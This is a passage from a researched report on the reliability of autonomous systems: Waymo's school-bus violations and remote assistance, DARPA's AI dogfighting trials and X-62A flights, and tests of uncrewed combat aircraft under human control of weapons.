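American drivers must stop for a school bus when its red lights are flashing and its stop arm is out. Federal regulators began investigating in October 2025 after a Waymo in Georgia failed to do so properly. Some of the cars slowed or stopped, then drove on. Waymo updated its software on 17 November and said its cars now did better than human drivers in these situations, but it refused a request from Austin's school district to suspend service (Axios, *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*, 2025).

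The violations continued. Austin's schools recorded 19 and Atlanta's recorded six. In one Austin case, the car moved off while a student was crossing the street. In November 2026 the federal regulator, NHTSA, opened a new inquiry covering 2,895 cars because most of the incidents it knew of had happened after the supposed fix (Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations*, 2026). Waymo replied that it had received no school-bus citation since March (St-Pierre, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*, 2026). This is encouraging, but schools were closed for much of that time, and police do not see every violation.

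School buses with flashing lights are common, but they are difficult for driverless cars because the combination of bus, signals, road layout and other drivers' behaviour varies much more than the traffic rule does. Crash statistics would not have revealed the fault, since the cars can pass many buses illegally before a car hits a child.

Waymo also recalled its cars earlier in 2026 because of flooded roads, and again relied on restrictions while it worked on the software. Keeping cars away from a hazard is sensible, though a private owner's car could not always do the same. It also makes the service less dependable, because floods and roadworks happen at unpredictable times.

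### How much the cars depend on remote staff

Published figures on remote assistance vary widely because companies count different things. In 2023 Cruise said that its cars received remote help 2 to 4 per cent of the time and requested it every four or five miles. It added that many requests were precautionary and that the cars resolved these themselves. Waymo's lower rate in California, one stop every 200 miles (roughly 1,760 a day), probably reflects both real progress and a narrower count.

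In February 2026 Waymo told a US senator that about 70 assistance agents were on duty at any time for a fleet of about 3,000 cars, too few to have been driving them. At a minute per request, 1,760 requests a day would keep only one or two agents busy on average. But in an emergency, such as San Francisco's power cut of December 2025, many cars can need help at once. If 500 cars each need a minute's help within the same five minutes, the company needs 100 agents immediately.

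Missy Cummings, an engineering professor at George Mason University who had flown fighters for the US Navy and advised NHTSA on safety, made a related criticism in IEEE Spectrum in 2023. She argued that driverless cars that stop when they are uncertain create a problem for everyone around them, including emergency crews, and that the remote centres meant to solve it depend on a wireless connection. In one case, about 20 Cruise cars lost contact with their centre and caused a jam that trapped a human driver. She regarded this as a failure of the whole system, which a test of the car's driving alone would miss.

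Waymo answers such criticism by saying that its staff advise the cars but do not drive them. It has compared the service to phoning a friend, since the car sends a question, takes the reply into account and remains in control. Its safety chief told the Senate much the same in February 2026.

Two NTSB investigations show where this defence holds and where it fails. In January 2026 a Waymo travelling at 17 miles an hour hit a child near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. The car braked by itself, and nobody at a distance could have reacted quickly enough to prevent the collision. Afterwards, a remote agent in Michigan called the emergency services and directed the car to the kerb.

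That same month in Austin, a Waymo stopped near a school bus and prompted a remote agent to confirm whether the vehicle was a school bus with active signals. The agent replied "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms, according to the NTSB. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, their drivers either making the same mistake or ignoring the law. Still, the Waymo had stopped correctly, and the agent's mistake led it to do something dangerous. The case drew attention to a Senate investigation of remote assistance, which the trade magazine School Bus Fleet reported soon afterwards.

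Cummings's criticism therefore still holds despite Waymo's reply, although it doesn't show that people secretly drive the cars. Remote staff are part of the safety system even when they only answer questions, and regulators need to know how often the cars ask and how often the staff answer wrongly. The same applies to Tesla. By Motorhead's count, remote operators intervened in five of the crashes Tesla has reported. If those operators steered or braked, the miles concerned should not count as driverless.

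## DARPA's dogfighting programme, from simulator to real jet

In May 2019, a few weeks after Musk promised a million robotaxis, DARPA announced a much narrower project, the Air Combat Evolution (ACE) programme. ACE would train software to win one-on-one dogfights, first in a simulator and then in real aircraft. Dogfighting was easy to score and simulate, and it suited DARPA's larger plan for software to handle the split-second manoeuvring while the pilot directed a group of uncrewed aircraft from the cockpit.

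Pilots would hand over the controls only to software they trusted. Tim Grayson, whose DARPA office ran ACE, said the programme was ultimately about "teaching humans to trust autonomy". Dogfighting is dangerous enough to test that trust, and air forces understand it thoroughly. Valpiani told The War Zone that instructors know what winning, losing and human error look like, so they can see how a program's errors differ. MeriTalk reported that Grayson used ACE as a prime example when explaining his distinction between open-world and closed-world tasks at a 2021 conference.

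Programs had fought pilots in simulators long before DARPA's 2020 trials. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (Pope, Ide and colleagues, 2021) traces research on automated air combat to the 1950s. In the 1970s NASA used a program as a practice opponent for pilots in a simulator at its Langley centre. The program calculated where several possible manoeuvres would leave the two aircraft, scored the results and flew the best one. In 2016 researchers described a program called ALPHA, whose rules they had tuned by a kind of simulated evolution. It defeated a graduate of the Air Force's weapons school in simulated missile combat. Most earlier learning programs either chose from ready-made manoeuvres or flew in crude simulators, whereas DARPA's contestants had to work the controls of a detailed simulated F-16.

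### The AlphaDogfight Trials

DARPA hired the Applied Physics Laboratory at Johns Hopkins University to build the simulator and run a preliminary contest. The agency chose eight teams, including a university institute, several small companies and Lockheed Martin, the largest US defence contractor (DeMay, White and colleagues, 2022, *AlphaDogfight Trials*). The teams started work at the end of September 2019. Javorsek, the Air Force colonel who managed ACE, recalled in Popular Science's *Watch a computer clobber a human pilot* that at the first trial, that November, their programs were still learning the fundamentals of flying. By the second, in January 2020, the leading programs flew something like the basic manoeuvres that fighter pilots learn.

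Each program set the simulated jet's stick, rudder and throttle 50 times a second. To score with the gun, it had to be between 500 and 3,000 feet from its opponent and point its nose to within one degree of it. While it held that position, it did damage at a rate that depended on the distance d in feet:

damage per second = (3,000 − d) / 2,500

The rate was 1 at 500 feet, 0.4 at 2,000 feet and zero at 3,000 feet. An aircraft lost when its health reached zero or when it dropped below 1,000 feet, which stood in for the ground. If both survived for five minutes, the fight was a draw.

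These rules favoured fast, accurate aiming. Two jets flying at each other at a combined 1,200 miles an hour cross the gun's range in about 1.4 seconds, enough time for a program to correct its aim about 70 times.

The finals took place online in August 2020. Heron Systems, a small company from Virginia, beat Aurora Flight Sciences by 17 kills to 2 in the semi-final and Lockheed Martin by 16 to 4 in the final. DeMay and colleagues attribute its success to aggressive and very accurate attacks from the front.

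Heron's program, Falco, then fought an Air National Guard pilot with the call sign Banger. He had flown the F-16 for more than 2,000 hours and had recently graduated from the Air Force's course for weapons instructors, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Easily Beats Human Fighter Pilot in DARPA Trial*. Each fight began with neither side at an advantage. Falco won all five without being hit, mostly by hitting Banger as the two jets first passed each other. The rules barred the programs from learning during the tournament, but Banger changed his tactics from round to round. In the last fight, he survived the early passes by manoeuvring sharply out of the plane in which the two jets were turning, but he still lost.

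Falco's five straight wins show, with 95 per cent confidence, only that it would win more than 55 per cent of such fights against the same pilot. But Pope and colleagues report that Lockheed Martin's program also beat a graduate of the weapons instructor course 5–0. Ten wins by two differently built programs are unlikely to be luck, though the contest's conditions may have favoured any competent program.

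### How the programs learned

Pope and colleagues built Lockheed Martin's program with reinforcement learning. The method is hard to apply to a dogfight because the simulator rewards only damage to the opponent, and an untrained program almost never gets its nose within one degree of another jet. The team therefore used reward shaping, adding smaller rewards and penalties that depended on the skill they were training. For example, they rewarded the program for getting behind its opponent and penalised it for flying too low or letting the opponent aim at it.

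They trained three policies, which are rules for turning the state of the fight into movements of the controls. Each had its own rewards.

| Policy | What the rewards favoured | How it fought |
|---|---|---|
| Control zone | A position behind the opponent that it cannot shake off | Pursued from behind |
| Aggressive shooter | Hits at close range, from any direction | Took damaging shots, even head-on, that left it open to a counter-attack |
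| Conservative shooter | Hits at any range, from any direction | Held a scoring position, even for few points, and evaded fire more readily |

A fourth policy, the selector, chose which of the three should fly and could switch between them ten times a second. The team trained those three first, then froze them while training the selector.

The program first fought simple scripted aircraft. Once it was winning more than half its fights, the team added stronger opponents, including earlier versions of the program. It eventually faced thirty opponents besides copies of itself, and fought more frequently against those that beat it most often. The individual policies took up to a month to train, and the selector up to a week. In a test of 300 fights against three standard opponents, the first version of the complete program won 157 and lost 105, while the version that entered the finals won 191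 and lost 57.

Heron's program needed more practice than a human career could provide. It went through about as many rounds as a pilot would by training all day, every day, for 31 years, according to Sue Halpern's New Yorker article, which Low (2022) reposted in *Air Force AI Fighter Pilots Are Strapped In*.

The way Lockheed Martin trained its program probably contributed to its loss in the final. The team had multiplied both aircraft's health by ten in training so that fights would last longer and give the two shooters more practice at firing and evading. Pope and colleagues suspect that this taught the program to favour its next position over an immediate hit. In the final it scored 7 per cent more shots than Falco, but from farther away, where they did less damage. Inside 800 feet it tended to break off the attack while Falco kept firing. The program's inputs also left out the opponent's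 remaining health, so the program could not detect when one more hit would win the fight.

Pope and colleagues argue that their more cautious program might still make a good wingman where survival matters and head-on gun attacks are not feasible. If they are right, the contest may have ranked the two programs in the wrong order for real combat.

### What made the contest easier for the program

The simulator always gave Falco its opponent's exact position, with no sensor errors. Even the robots in the 2007 Urban Challenge had to find other cars with their own sensors.

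*Ready, Fire, Aim*, a critique by Browne, Harp and two other Air Force officers, overstates the difference when it says that the human pilot had no such advantage. DeMay and colleagues designed the pilot's virtual-reality display to match the information the program received. It showed the opponent's distance, relative height and closing speed, and an icon pointed towards the opponent when it was out of view. But Banger had to read the display while flying, whereas Falco received numbers it could act on at once.

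Aiming was also simpler than with a real gun, because the simulator did not model individual shots. A program scored by pointing its aircraft's nose at the opponent's current position, whereas a pilot firing at a crossing target has to aim ahead of it, since the target moves while the bullets are in the air.

In *Welcome to the future of air combat*, Hunt notes that the contest also left out missiles, radar, wingmen, other threats, fuel concerns, and rules on when a pilot may fire. Falco only had to plan the next five to ten seconds of manoeuvring. Hunt argues that an aircraft fighting this way in a battle with several aircraft would almost certainly lose.

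Falco was also not bound by rules that had shaped Banger's habits. In training, Air Force pilots must stay at least 500 feet apart and fire the gun only within set angles. The Center for Public Integrity said the distance prevents collisions and, in combat, keeps a pilot from flying through the wreckage of a jet he has just shot down. Banger said he was reluctant to risk a collision and that the program exploited this.

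Falco stayed within the F-16's physical limits, and at least one simplification favoured Banger. He fought from a chair, without the strong g-forces that tire a pilot in tight turns. In a real jet, those forces would have handicapped him but not the software.

Javorsek warned in The Next Web's *An AI just embarrassed the US Air Force in a virtual dogfight* (2020) that Falco might have won by exploiting a flaw in the simulator, "latching onto some weird digital artifact" that nobody had considered. He told Fortune (2020) that pilots never trust results from simulation alone. He estimated that even if DARPA had a perfect system ready that day, putting it into a combat fighter would take about ten years.

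### Whether pilots would let the software fly

DARPA studied the pilots as well as the software. In a simulator at the University of Iowa, software flew the dogfight while pilots managed a separate, simplified air battle on a screen. Researchers recorded how often each pilot looked up to check on the software and whether the pilot switched it off.

In the experiments that Halpern watched one day in 2021, a year after the 5–0 win, the software came from Heron and two other finalists. Most pilots trusted it when it behaved well and took over when it did not. One stopped a fight because the enemy had started to turn towards him, although he was in no immediate danger. Another let the software continue as the two aircraft chased each other in circles, then complained that in a real battle he would eventually have run out of fuel or been shot down by a second enemy.

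ACE's managers had reason to worry about false alarms, because people may switch off or weaken a safety system that interferes too often. The Air Force already had a system that takes the controls when a jet is about to hit the ground. In early tests it sometimes pulled up for no reason, and test pilots distrusted it for years, even though it went on to save at least eleven lives. Uber had the same problem with unnecessary braking.

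### From the simulator to the X-62A

In September 2020 the US defence secretary, Mark Esper, announced that the simulations would lead to a real contest between full-size aircraft in 2024 (Javorsek, 2021, *Air Combat Simulation and Training*). DARPA planned to start with small drones, move on to the L-39, a light jet trainer, and only then use an F-16. A contractor flew an L-39 over Lake Ontario twenty times to measure how it handled. According to Halpern, four L-39s were due to fight there in 2024.

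DARPA then went straight to a heavily modified two-seat F-16, the X-62A or VISTA, at the Air Force's test pilot school at Edwards Air Force Base in California. The jet's computers can make it handle like other aircraft, and a recent upgrade allowed outside software to fly it. DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) reports that skipping the small aircraft saved the agency a year or more.

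The first flights took place over several days in early December 2022. The four developers were EpiSci, PhysicsAI, the Applied Physics Laboratory and Shield AI, which had bought Heron Systems the year before. Their programs flew a real jet but fought simulated opponents with simulated weapons. Valpiani said in a video quoted by DefenseScoop (2024) that machine-learning software had never before controlled a fighter's flight path.

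In September 2023 the X-62A flew against a crewed F-16 for the first time. The test team began with defensive manoeuvres, moved on to attacks, and finished by flying the jets nose to nose. The jets came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles an hour. Defense News (2024) gave this as the speed of the jets, but Valpiani's remarks to The War Zone suggest that it was their closing speed, which would have left them just over a second from collision.

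Between December 2022 and September 2023 the X-62A made 21 test flights for the programme. Two pilots on board monitored the systems and switched between programs. They could disengage the software at any time but never needed to during the dogfights, according to Edwards Air Force Base. This is good evidence that the software could manoeuvre safely under close supervision, but only weak evidence about how rarely it would fail. Even if the pilots had no reason to take over on any of the 21 flights, the true rate of flights requiring a takeover could be as high as one in eight, at 95 per cent confidence.

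The Air Force has not disclosed who won, and Valpiani declined to say, citing national security. The 2023 flights therefore showed that learned software could fly a fighter close to another, but not that it could beat a pilot in the air, as Falco had in the simulator.

Esper's forecast still came true early, unlike almost all the public forecasts for driverless cars. It was easier to meet because he had promised a test rather than a service. The aircraft flew over a military range with two pilots on board, and no member of the public had to rely on it.

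### How the team handled the simulation gap

A program trained in a simulator learns how the simulated jet responds, which differs from how a real one does. The same stick movement turns an aircraft by different amounts depending on its speed and altitude, the air temperature, and whether it is carrying missiles or an extra fuel tank. If the simulator models any of these effects inaccurately, the program learns them inaccurately too.

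In simulation, Pope and colleagues found that identical copies of their network, given identical inputs, produced outputs that differed by about one part in a million on different graphics processors. At 50 control steps a second, these differences grew until the program lost a fight on one machine that it would have won on another. The team solved this by cutting off the extra decimal places in the program's inputs and outputs. On a real jet, wind or a worn control surface could add larger errors.

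Hefron, who by then managed ACE, reported that the first live flights differed in some ways from the simulations but had no major problems. Engineers could change the X-62A's software quickly, which made such differences easier to correct. They updated the programs overnight and flew them again the next morning, according to Flying's *DARPA Achieves Major Breakthrough with AI-Controlled Aircraft*. The Test Pilot School's research director said they had "crammed" an entire simulator laboratory into an F-16, according to The War Zone's *AI Is Now Dogfighting With Fighter Pilots In The Air*. Bill Gray, the school's chief test pilot, told Copp (2024) of the Associated Press that everything before the first flight was "guesswork". Copp reported that the team also fed data from the flights back into the simulator, so that the programs could train on a more accurate version of the aircraft.

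The engineers changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over the 21 flights. The figure shows how fast they could work, but it is a poor measure of the gap between simulation and real flight, because a change may fix a serious fault or just add a feature for the next test.

Flying with safety pilots also let the team find errors one at a time. Valpiani explained that they gave the programs good information about the other aircraft at first. If a manoeuvre went wrong, they could look for the cause in the flying rather than in a faulty sensor. Developers of driverless cars test on closed tracks for a similar reason, but they have to add perception before they can offer any service.

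### Kendall's flight and the Air Force's correction

On 2 May 2024 Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, rode in the X-62A's front seat during mock combat with a crewed F-16. The jets flew at more than 550 miles an hour and came within 1,000 feet of each other. Copp reported that the X-62A had by then made about two dozen such flights since the first in September.

Kendall called it "roughly an even fight", according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force’s Kendall*. He said the opposing pilot was very good, with two or three thousand hours of experience, and that the software would have done better against a less experienced pilot (Sandboxx's *The Air Force’s dogfighting AI is already roughly equal in skill*).

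This is the most direct public comparison between the software and a pilot in real aircraft, but it is one passenger's impression. Kendall gave no scores, and he was promoting the Air Force's plan to buy large numbers of uncrewed jets. Still, his judgement fits the other evidence. A program that easily beat experts in a simulator might well only match them in the air, where its information was worse and it could not ignore the risk of collision.

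The Air Force's press release also misdescribed the flight. The version that Air Force Reserve Command published said the controls "remained untouched" by Kendall and the safety pilot throughout. Flying magazine repeated the claim. Browne and colleagues found that it was untrue, because the software had been active only during limited parts of the flight. When they asked the Air Force's public affairs office about the overstatements, the office corrected the release.

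They also note that the X-62A could not take off, fly to the practice area, set up the fight, end it safely, return to base or land by itself. Most of these limits are less serious than they sound, since other aircraft already take off and land automatically, and the programme had not set out to automate a whole mission. A more important limit on their list is that the X-62A could not dogfight unless its opponent kept sending it good information about the opponent's position.

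### What the aircraft could not see

ACE had planned from the start to supply this information, and engineers fitted both jets with electronic pods to transmit it. The data was noisier than in the simulator, but it came from a cooperating aircraft, so the software never had to search for its opponent. That is far easier than working from brief sightings of an enemy.

Replacing the link is difficult because an opponent in a close dogfight is hard to track with sensors. A radar in the nose covers only a cone ahead of the aircraft, and the opponent spends much of the fight outside it. Cameras all round the aircraft can cover the gaps, but a single image does not directly measure the opponent's distance or closing speed. Waymo adds lidar and radar to its cars' cameras partly for this reason. Other aircraft could send their own measurements, but when the two fighters are very close together, these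 may be too coarse to show them separately on a display.

The X-62A had no sensors that could track an opponent in every direction. In April 2024 Hefron expected the next step to come from Project VENOM, an Air Force programme to modify six F-16s so they could sense their surroundings and test several autonomous aircraft together. Valpiani said there was also a plan to add sensing to the work ACE had begun.

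DARPA's follow-on programme, AIR, had an AI agent flying a modified F-16 by July 2026. It is meant to include integrated sensors, but it concerns missile combat beyond visual range. Detecting an aircraft far ahead is a different problem from keeping track of one that is circling behind, so progress on the first would not show that software can do the second.

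## Uncrewed fighters beyond visual range, 2025 to 2026

Pilots in modern air battles often shoot down aircraft they never see. *Trends in Air-to-Air Combat* (2015), by John Stillion of the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments, compiles data on more than 1,450 air-to-air kills since 1965. Guns accounted for about two-thirds of kills in the late 1960s, but only about one in twenty between 1990 and 2002. In the two decades before the study, most kills came from fights beyond visual range.

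Those two decades had few air battles, and in most of them the United States and its allies, helped by radar aircraft, fought much weaker air forces. Two well-equipped sides might fight at closer range, because each would try to blind the other's sensors. Even so, gunfights like the ones Falco won in DARPA's contest have almost disappeared.

### What a long-range fight demands

Most of the missiles in the American tests were AIM-120s. After launch, an AIM-120 steers towards a position that the launching aircraft gives it. The aircraft corrects that position over a data link until the missile is close enough to find the target with its own small radar.

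The range of such a missile depends on what the target does after launch. Suppose a missile averages 900 metres per second and can fly 60 kilometres, which takes 67 seconds. A target approaching at 300 metres per second covers 20 kilometres in that time, so the missile can hit it from 80 kilometres away. If the target turns and flees at launch, the missile can catch it only from within 40 kilometres. A pilot who fires early gives the enemy time to escape, but waiting may bring the pilot within range of the enemy's missiles.

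These decisions unfold over tens of seconds, so Falco's quick, accurate aim would matter far less here, and information matters more. A fighter that switches on its radar reveals its position, so pilots often rely on measurements from other aircraft. Software combines these measurements into tracks, each an estimate of one object's position and speed. The enemy jams radars and data links and releases decoys, so a track may be out of date or may not correspond to any aircraft.

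### India and Pakistan, May 2025

On 7 May 2025 India attacked sites in Pakistan that it linked to the killing of tourists in Kashmir. Reuters reported in August that the air battle that followed lasted about an hour and involved some 110 aircraft. A Chinese-built Pakistani J-10 fighter shot down at least one of India's French-built Rafales with a Chinese PL-15 missile, from about 200 kilometres away according to Pakistani officials. The Indian pilots believed the missile's range was about 150 kilometres, so they thought they were out of reach.

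Pakistani officials told Reuters that a surveillance plane farther back had sent its radar picture to the J-10s, which could then approach with their own radars off. They also claimed to have jammed Indian systems, but Indian officials disputed this. The two governments' accounts of the losses conflict. India admitted losing aircraft but gave no number, while Pakistan claimed to have shot down at least five. India later claimed to have shot down six Pakistani aircraft, most of them with ground-launched missiles.

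If Reuters' account is right, the Rafale's pilot was in danger because of a wrong number in an intelligence estimate. A program trained in a simulator with the same error would have learned to fly just as far forward.

### Telling friends from enemies and civilians

Before firing at a distant track, someone has to identify it. Military aircraft carry transponders that automatically answer a coded radio query. A correct answer is strong evidence that the aircraft is friendly. The lack of one is only weak evidence that it is an enemy, because airliners without military codes and friendly aircraft with failed transponders also can't answer correctly.

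On 14 April 1994, two American F-15 pilots shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people aboard. The pilots had queried the helicopters' transponders and received no steady friendly reply, partly because the helicopters were using the wrong code for the area. They then flew past to identify the helicopters by sight, and mistook them for Iraqi ones. The crew of an American radar plane had been in contact with the Black Hawks earlier but did not warn the pilots.

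Automation contributed more directly to a second case, in March 2003, when a ground-based American Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado returning from Iraq and killed both crew members. The Patriot's software had classified the aircraft as an incoming anti-radar missile because of its flight path, and the battery received no transponder reply. British investigators found that the classification criteria were too broad. Misidentification also endangers civilians. In 1988 the crew of the US cruiser Vincennes mistook an Iranian airliner for an attacking fighter and shot it down, killing 290 people.

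In all three cases, a person decided to fire based on wrong information. Requiring a human to approve each shot therefore protects friendly forces and civilians only if that person can tell when the information is wrong.

### Centaur and the Gripen E

The first well-publicised flights of an AI pilot in long-range combat took place in Sweden. Between 28 May and 3 June 2025, Centaur, a program from the German defence company Helsing, flew a Gripen E fighter three times for the jet's manufacturer, Saab. A pilot on board handed control to Centaur, which manoeuvred for a missile shot and signalled to the pilot when to fire.

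On the third flight, Centaur flew against a real Gripen D. Saab said the Gripen E's own sensors supplied the target data. This was an advance on DARPA's dogfights, in which the opponent transmitted its position, although a nose radar can also keep a distant opponent in view more easily than a close one.

The Gripen E is a production fighter, whereas DARPA had used a modified research jet. Saab had separated the software that keeps the Gripen flying from the software that handles tactics, so engineers could add Centaur without rewriting the flight controls. The flights showed that a program could conduct this kind of engagement on real sensor data. But Saab published no score, and it is unclear how freely the Gripen D's pilot could manoeuvre or whether anyone jammed the sensors, so the flights did not show how often the program would win.

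### Drones that hit real targets

Turkey and Australia were the first to fire air-to-air missiles from jet drones of this type (Trevithick, 2026, *YFQ-44A Fury ‘Fighter Drone’ Has Fired Its First AIM-120 AMRAAM Missile*). Late in 2025, a Turkish Kizilelma launched two Gökdoğan missiles, one of which shot down a jet-powered target drone. The Kizilelma's manufacturer, Baykar, said the aircraft had tracked the target with its own radar.

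In December 2025 an Australian MQ-28 Ghost Bat, which Boeing builds, destroyed a Phoenix target drone with an AIM-120 missile. According to Boeing, a crewed Super Hornet fighter found and tracked the target, then shared the data with the MQ-28 and an E-7A radar plane. The MQ-28 moved into position, and the E-7A's crew authorised the shot.

Unlike the later American shots, these tests used a solid object for the missile to find and hit. But target drones do not shoot back, and neither country reported that its target used any deception. Even if the two systems had been identical, two hits in two attempts would be consistent with a true success rate as low as 22 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence.

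That same month, software from Shield AI, which had bought Falco's developer, flew two US Navy target drones over a California sea range. Shield AI (2026) said the test combined live and virtual elements. An official quoted by NAVAIR (2026), the Navy's aviation command, called it the Navy's first fully autonomous flight on a mission "beyond the visual range of the remote-control operator". This means that the operator could not see the drones; it does not describe the distance to an enemy.

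### The American aircraft

The US Air Force is testing two collaborative combat aircraft, General Atomics' YFQ-42A Vengeance and Anduril's YFQ-44A Fury. It ordered both into production in June 2026, before either had fired a missile or taken orders from a fighter pilot in flight. Breaking Defense's *In first, Air Force fires live shot off CCA wingman drone* (2026) reports that each costs roughly 28 million dollars, about a third as much as an F-35A. The Air Force wants at least 500 by 2032, according to Rogoway's *YFQ-42A Vengeance Fires Its First Missile* (2026). For 2027 it requested 2.37 billion dollars for the programme, more than half of it for further research and development (Air Force Times, *Air Force completes first-ever CCA live-fire test with Anduril YFQ-44A*, 2026).

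Anduril, Shield AI and Collins Aerospace are competing to supply the software that flies the drones. Shield AI's program, Hivemind, first flew a YFQ-44A early in 2026, weeks after the Air Force announced the company's selection. Calibre Defence's *Anduril’s YFQ-44A completes test flight with Hivemind from Shield AI* reports that the tests covered mission manoeuvres and logic as well as stable flight, and that Collins' software flew a YFQ-42A for four hours. Swapping programs this quickly suggests that the connection between software and airframe works well, but it doesn't show that the software has good tactical judgement.

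A YFQ-42A crashed in the California desert in the spring, and the Air Force grounded the type for about a month before flights resumed in May. One crash is weak evidence about reliability without the number of hours flown. The Air Force ordered the aircraft a month after lifting the grounding, so the crash had less effect on the programme than Cruise's crash had on driverless taxis.

### The missile shots of July and November

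The YFQ-44A fired an AIM-120 over the Mojave Desert in July. An official photograph of the aircraft, the U.S. Air Force's *Test phase* (2026), is dated 10 July. Mark Shushnar, an Anduril vice president, told reporters that the aircraft took off, Anduril's software received a target track, an operator ordered an attack, and the aircraft fired.

The target was "digital", meaning it existed only as data. General Kenneth Wilsbach, the Air Force's chief of staff, told Breaking Defense that the missile "was tracking the target". Radar cannot detect a target that isn't physically there, so the missile was presumably following a position it received electronically. The shot therefore tested the steps from order to launch, and perhaps the missile's guidance early in its flight, but not whether the drone could find an enemy or the missile could home in on one.

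Accounts differ on whether the missile had a warhead. An Air Force spokesperson said it was inert, but D'Urso (2026), in *YFQ-44A CCA Fires AIM-120 AMRAAM for the First Time*, pointed to coloured bands that normally indicate explosives and fuel. This matters little here because the missile had nothing to hit.

In November the YFQ-42A fired an AIM-120 at another digital target, over the Navy's China Lake range. The Air Force announced the test at the end of the month, so some reports date it to December. The YFQ-44A carries its missiles under its wings, whereas the YFQ-42A released this one from inside its body, which helps keep a stealthy aircraft hard to detect on radar (D'Urso, 2026, *YFQ-42 Vengeance Becomes First CCA to Fire AMRAAM from Internal Weapons Bay*). This was an advance in the aircraft's design, but as a test of the software it largely repeated the one in July.

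### Taking orders from a fighter

An F-22 pilot had already commanded a different drone, General Atomics' MQ-20 Avenger, over Nevada on 21 October 2025. The pilot used a tablet in the cockpit, according to Defense One's *The pilot of an F-22 just controlled a drone wingman in flight* (2025). A company spokesman told TWZ that the mission was hypothetical (*F-22 Pilot Controls MQ-20 Drone From The Cockpit In Mock Combat Mission*). General Atomics paid for that flight itself, then repeated the pairing with the Air Force early in 2026 using government-supplied software, according to its *GA-ASI and USAF Demonstrate Manned-Unmanned Teaming With F-22 and MQ-20* (2026).

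Both new drones flew alongside crewed fighters in the summer of 2026, but the fighters did not control them. An F-22 pilot first directed one of them, a YFQ-44A, in early October. *F-22 Controls Collaborative Combat Aircraft In Flight For The First Time* (D'Urso, 2026) reports that the pilot gave "high-level tactical directives" and the drone's software worked out the manoeuvres and carried out simulated combat tasks. The Air Force compared the pilot to a quarterback, the American football player who calls the plays.

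Shield AI told Comoglio (2026, *Shield AI Hivemind Flies Multiple Air Force CCAs in Formation*) that its Hivemind software flew several of the Air Force's drones in formation on 26 October. The drones also carried out tactics for fighting enemy aircraft beyond visual range, according to Stassis (2026, *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers*). Of all the American tests, this came closest to a real long-range fight, in which several aircraft have to divide the work. But Shield AI's announcement was about executing tactics, which is easier than choosing the right one against an enemy who is trying to defeat it.

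On 3 December the Air Force confirmed that its drones had left Nevada for a harder trial, Emerald Flag, their first exercise with a large mixed force. *USAF 'Fighter Drones' Fly Cross-Country To Their First Large Scale Exercise* (Trevithick and Altman, 2026) reports that flight trackers followed two of each type to Tyndall Air Force Base in Florida. The Air Force had released no results by 5 December.

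| Test | What the software decided | What a human decided | Source of target data | Was the opponent free to act? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centaur in a Gripen E, May–June 2025 | Manoeuvres, and when to recommend a shot | Whether to fire | The jet's own sensors, on the third flight | A real Gripen D on the third flight; its freedom is unclear |
| F-22 and MQ-20, October 2025 | How to fly the task | The task | Not public | No; hypothetical mission |
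| Turkish Kizilelma, late 2025 | Not public | Not public | Its own radar | No; target drone |
| Australian MQ-28, December 2025 | How to move into position | Whether to fire | A crewed fighter | No; target drone |
| Two Navy target drones, December 2025 | How to fly the mission | Not public | Not public | Unclear; partly virtual test |
| YFQ-44A missile shot, July 2026 | How to carry out the attack | Whether to attack | A track sent to the aircraft | No; digital target |
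| F-22 and YFQ-44A, October 2026 | Manoeuvres | The tactical task | Not public | No sign of one; simulated combat tasks |
| Hivemind formation, October 2026 | Formation flying and execution of tactics | Not public | Not public | Not public |
| YFQ-42A missile shot, November 2026 | How to carry out the launch | Whether to fire | Digital target data | No; digital target |

Only Centaur's third flight clearly involved both an aircraft's own sensors and a crewed opponent, and no test in the table is known to have included jamming, decoys or civilian traffic. The tests show steady progress in flying, communicating and launching missiles, but they have produced very little public evidence about identification, which the pilots of 1994 and the Patriot crew of 2003 got wrong.

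### From fighting alone to close direction

In 2023 senior American officials were preparing the public for aircraft that could fight on their own. Air Force Secretary Frank Kendall told the New York Times that November that a side that refused to let its machines make individual decisions would lose to one that did. An enemy will try to jam the link between a drone and its operator, and a drone that needs the operator's permission cannot fight once the link is lost.

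During 2024 the emphasis moved towards closer human direction. Kendall came to describe drones tightly controlled by crewed aircraft that were close enough to use a direct, jam-resistant link. A drone that lost contact would return to base by default, which he acknowledged would take it out of the fight.

He still seems to trust the software. After his flight in DARPA's jet in May 2024, he told the Associated Press that he would trust such a program to decide whether to launch weapons, though he also promised human oversight. The new emphasis could reflect doubts about identification or commanders' wish to stay in charge, and public statements do not show which mattered more.

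By 2026 the U.S. Air Force had stated, in *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program*, that the drones "will not autonomously employ weapons" and that the decision to release a weapon "remains exclusively with a human operator". This is stricter than the Defense Department's general directive on autonomous weapons. The directive, as revised in January 2023, required "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which does not necessarily mean a person approving each shot.

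The Air Force's rule leaves some room for interpretation. In the same announcement General Dale White, who oversees the Pentagon's most important weapons programmes, said the drones could carry out the firing sequence autonomously "within pilot-defined parameters". That could mean that a pilot approves one missile at one identified aircraft seconds before launch, or that a pilot sets limits on place, time and type of target and the drone fires when a tracked object meets them. The July test was close to the first arrangement, since an operator ordered the attack on a particular target. White's wording could also cover something closer to the second, and the longer the gap between approval and launch, the more likely the situation is to have changed.

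The pilot in the October test acted much like a remote assistant for a driverless car, giving instructions while the software did the flying. But Waymo's cars usually drive for many miles without remote help, while the current rule requires a person for every use of a drone's weapons.

The pilot also has much less attention to spare than Waymo's remote staff, who sit at desks. An F-22 pilot flies alone, often within range of enemy missiles. According to Trevithick and Altman, one Air Force general has warned that pilots who control these drones risk being overwhelmed by data. The October test paired one pilot with one drone, so it could not show how many drones a pilot can direct while fighting.

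## Fighting one opponent and driving among many people

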